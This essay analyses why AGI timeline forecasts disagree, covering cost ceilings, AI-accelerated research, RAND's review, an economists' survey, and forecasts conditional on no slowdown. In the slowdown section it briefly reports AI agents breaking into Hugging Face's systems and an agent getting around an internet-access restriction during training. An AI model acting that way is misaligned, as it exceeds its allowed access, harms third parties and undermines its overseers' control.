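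**The cost ceiling.** LEAP's definition allows AI to cost up to five times as much as a person, while HLMI requires it to be cheaper. No survey has asked the same people about both limits. How much the difference changes a forecast date depends on how quickly prices fall. Suppose an AI can do a bookkeeper's work at five times her wage. The AI's price would match her wage after 2.3 years if it halved every year, or after seven months if it halved every three months. A forecaster who expects prices to keep falling fast can therefore nearly ignore the ceiling, unless the work needs a new model that costs far more to run than its predecessors.

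**AI speeding up AI research.** In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its coding dates three to five years later, partly because it expected AI to speed up AI research less. This is the closest thing to a measurement of the feedback loop's effect, but the group also changed other parts of its model, so the loop's share of the shift is unknown.

People who agree on how much research AI does can also disagree about whether it speeds up progress. RAND's review points out that automating more research may only be enough to maintain the existing pace. If each year's improvements take twice as much work to find as the last year's, a company needs twice as much research labour each year to keep improving at the same rate. AI could supply that extra labour without progress getting any faster.

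*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) takes the possibility of acceleration more seriously. It reports that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, but it also notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A forecaster who expects such failures to disappear with the next few models will predict a much earlier date than one who thinks most research resembles the tasks GPT-6 fails.

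Two forecasters can accept the same test scores and still disagree by more than a decade about when AI will be able to do the remaining work. Suppose AI can do 80% of a bookkeeper's tasks, up from 70% a year ago. One forecaster expects it to gain another ten percentage points each year, so it will do all the tasks in two years. The other thinks the remaining tasks are the hardest, and that each further five points will take twice as long as the five before. The last five took six months, so the remaining 20 points would take one, two, four and eight years, or 15 years in total.

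The RAND paper makes the same point: a system that beats people in 80% of fields might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is left. The disagreement matters most for definitions that require nearly everything, such as HLMI, and less for the typical-adult threshold, which requires only most paid tasks that need no physical work. In the bookkeeper example, the second forecaster expects AI to do 90% of the tasks in three years, only two years later than the first forecaster does.

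In 2025, forecasts moved later partly because of concern about the remaining tasks. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian, quotes Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*. He said that many people had pushed their dates back as they realised how uneven AI's performance was, and that a scenario like *AI 2027* would require many more practical skills. He also mentioned the enormous inertia of the real world. That inertia is a reason to expect society to change slowly, but not to expect AI to be slow to learn tasks such as bookkeeping.

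LEAP's experts and superforecasters differ by only three years, but individuals within each group disagree by much more, so the forecast depends more on which person is asked than on which group they belong to. Even assuming AGI arrives this century, the experts give a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065.

Access to information may matter more than profession. In August 2026, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher was about 2030. After METR's report from inside Anthropic in November, his group's medians were all in 2027, a change of roughly three years for someone who already followed the subject full time. New models had also come out during those three months, so the change doesn't isolate the effect of inside information.

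People can also misjudge work they see at first hand. RAND's review describes an experiment in which METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on programming tasks in early 2025. Experienced developers took 19% longer with the tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since, and METR's more recent measurements show a speed-up. Still, the developers' error was large, and several of the 2027 forecasts rely on what staff at AI companies say about their own productivity.

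Companies other than Anthropic also say that AI is speeding up their work. The post *2027*, on the personal blog therandomarchivist, reports that Alphabet's head, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2026 that AI was already making Google's training and releases faster, and that he expected more acceleration over the next twelve months. Outsiders have no measurement from Google to compare with METR's. A forecaster who believes such statements will expect the loop to be running at several companies, while a more sceptical one will count only Anthropic.

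### RAND's account of the disagreement

RAND's review sorts the arguments into three questions. Can AI companies reach AGI by scaling up current methods, or do they need new ones? How quickly will AI change the economy once it has the ability? And how quickly will AI improve after it reaches the human level in important areas?

People who think current methods are enough for AGI, and that AI will speed up its own development, expect it in the late 2020s or early 2030s. People who think deep learning needs a few specific additions expect AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s. Those who think deep learning needs replacing expect it in the 2050s or later. The review also describes "economic sceptics", who may expect very capable AI soon but don't expect it to transform the economy until the 2040s or later.

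A computer scientist who says 2030 and an economist who says 2045 can both be right, because the computer scientist may be predicting when the first system will be able to do the work and the economist when it will affect employment. Only the computer scientist's date is relevant to the typical-adult threshold.

The review also suggests that it would help settle the question about current methods to see whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train do well on long problems that don't resemble their training data. Higher scores on existing tests would change few minds, because both sides expect them. One reason the models might not do well on such problems is a shortage of text to learn from. The review cites an estimate that developers will use up the supply of good public text written by people sometime between 2026 and 2032. AI-generated data may or may not replace it.

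RAND rates growth in computing power, investment, and the general shift towards earlier dates as highly robust evidence, and gives specific predicted years a low rating. This order is sensible, but RAND probably rates the general shift too highly. It argues that the shift is stronger evidence because surveys, forecasting platforms and models all show it independently. But it also acknowledges that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them all to make the same errors. ChatGPT's release alone could have moved all these forecasts earlier.

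The review was also an experiment in using AI. Language models wrote most of the text in late 2025, and RAND's researchers directed, corrected and checked it. The researchers say the models sometimes invented references, and that each author checked every reference. At least one mistake got through. The review takes its definition of HLMI from Müller and Bostrom's 2016 survey instead of the survey it cites, which sets a far higher bar. The mistake makes AI researchers look much more pessimistic about ordinary work than their answers imply.

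RAND doesn't choose a date. It advises governments to prepare for several possible futures rather than argue about exact probabilities, much as defence planners prepare for an invasion they think unlikely. That is reasonable advice for a government, but it doesn't help someone who needs odds to decide, for example, whether to start a three-year accountancy course.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about the economy

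*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of experts' disagreement is about AI and how much is about economics. The study, a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the National Bureau of Economic Research, surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

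Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Participants estimated the probability of each scenario, then forecast economic growth and other outcomes, overall and for each scenario.

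On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Their median forecast for annual growth in 2030 was 2.5% overall and 3.3% if progress was rapid.

To see how the study separates the two kinds of disagreement, take two economists who both expect 2.5% growth without rapid progress. The first gives rapid progress a 10% chance and thinks it would bring 3% growth. The second gives it a 20% chance and thinks it would bring 5%. Their overall forecasts are

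0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 2.5% = 2.55%

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 3%

If the second economist adopted the first one's probability, her forecast would fall to 2.75%. If she kept her own probability and adopted the first one's view of the effect, it would fall to 2.6%. Most of their disagreement is therefore about economics.

Karger and colleagues did a similar calculation for all the economists together, using variance, a standard measure of spread. About 84% of the variance in their forecasts of growth in 2030 came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about how likely rapid progress was accounted for only 0.3%. The pattern was similar for employment, household income and inequality. In 2025 Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion, that people disagreed "about the AI, not about the economics".

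The 0.3% is so low partly because economists think even rapid progress would have a modest effect by 2030. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% adds only 0.13 points to a growth forecast. The probability matters far more to people who expect rapid AI to multiply growth several times over, and by the study's own account, it may not have captured the most extreme views in the industry.

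The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, although this is where economists disagreed most about AI. The middle half of them gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% to 60%. Any effect of that disagreement on growth is counted in the share attributed to economics. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are close (2.0% and 2.6%), so a rough calculation suggests that the disagreement explains only about a tenth of that share, which is too little to overturn the result.

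The scenarios combined progress in robotics with progress in office work, so two people could also imagine different things when they read "rapid". Karger and colleagues found from the written explanations that people who departed from the description mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. They concluded that the ambiguity probably had a limited effect.

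The study is good evidence about forecasts of growth and employment, but it doesn't explain why one expert expects AGI in 2027 and another in 2050. LEAP's members answered a shorter version of the same survey in February 2026. They gave rapid progress a higher probability than Karger and colleagues' participants did, yet their economic forecasts were much the same. An economist's modest growth forecast for 2030 is therefore weak evidence that she expects AI to improve slowly.

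### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

A conditional forecast gives the date of an event on the assumption that something else does or doesn't happen. The AI Futures Project's November medians in 2027 are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing down. AI Impacts' date of 2042 for HLMI is conditional on science continuing without major disruption, and LEAP's 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Turning any of these into an ordinary forecast requires estimating how likely the assumption is and what happens if it fails.

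The 2027 dates are based on the assumption that no one coordinates to slow AI progress. Mowshowitz (TheZvi) writes that companies or governments might act together to limit the pace, or even pause development of the most advanced AI, and that the dates would then be later.

Several companies briefly paused some of their work in 2026. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said in August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

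OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September one of its agents got around a restriction on internet access during training. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models until it was confident in its safeguards. It also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A pause on tools directly affects whether AI can do paid work, because jobs such as bookkeeping require using a computer.

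In September Amodei called on the industry to pace its progress, to gain "an extra year or two". Altman agreed in principle, and Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Having evaluators there doesn't slow a company down, though they can report how fast it is moving.

By late November, neither company's releases had fallen close to a year behind. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI had also published figures on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, had improved over time. OpenAI asked other companies to publish their figures too, and proposed using perplexity to set a common pace. A shared measure would make an agreement easier to check, but companies would still have to agree on a limit.

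The effect of a possible slowdown is easy to calculate. Let F(t) be the chance that AI reaches some milestone by the end of year t if nobody slows down. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that delays everything by two years, the chance becomes

0.7 × F(t) + 0.3 × F(t − 2)

The table applies this to a made-up forecaster who has a median at the end of 2027.

| By the end of | Nobody slows down | 30% chance of a two-year delay |
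|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 35% |
| 2028 | 65% | 46% |
| 2029 | 73% | 66% |
| 2030 | 78% | 74% |
| 2031 | 81% | 79% |

The average delay is 0.3 × 2 years, or about seven months, but the median moves about 15 months later, to March 2029. The slowdown shifts 15 percentage points of probability from 2027 to 2029, so the cumulative probability rises only from 35% to 46% during 2028 and passes 50% early in 2029. By 2031 the two forecasts are almost the same.

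This calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely however fast AI is progressing. But companies and governments are more likely to act when AI is improving quickly and causing incidents, as in 2026, so a slowdown would affect the earliest dates most. If the whole 30% chance of a slowdown came from futures in which AI would otherwise reach the milestone in 2027, the chance for 2027 would drop from 50% to 20%, and the median would move to May 2029.

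A slowdown might delay the typical-adult threshold less than it delays a superhuman AI researcher. If companies stopped training larger models, they could still make existing ones more reliable and connect them to office software. A pause on the use of tools would instead delay office work most.

Forecasts can also change what they predict, as RAND's review points out. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. A forecast of AGI in 2027 could attract money and bring the date closer, or it could persuade companies and governments to slow down and so prove wrong. Anyone grading the 2027 forecasts at the end of next year will need to know whether a slowdown took place, so forecasters who want a fair grade should publish the odds of one separately.
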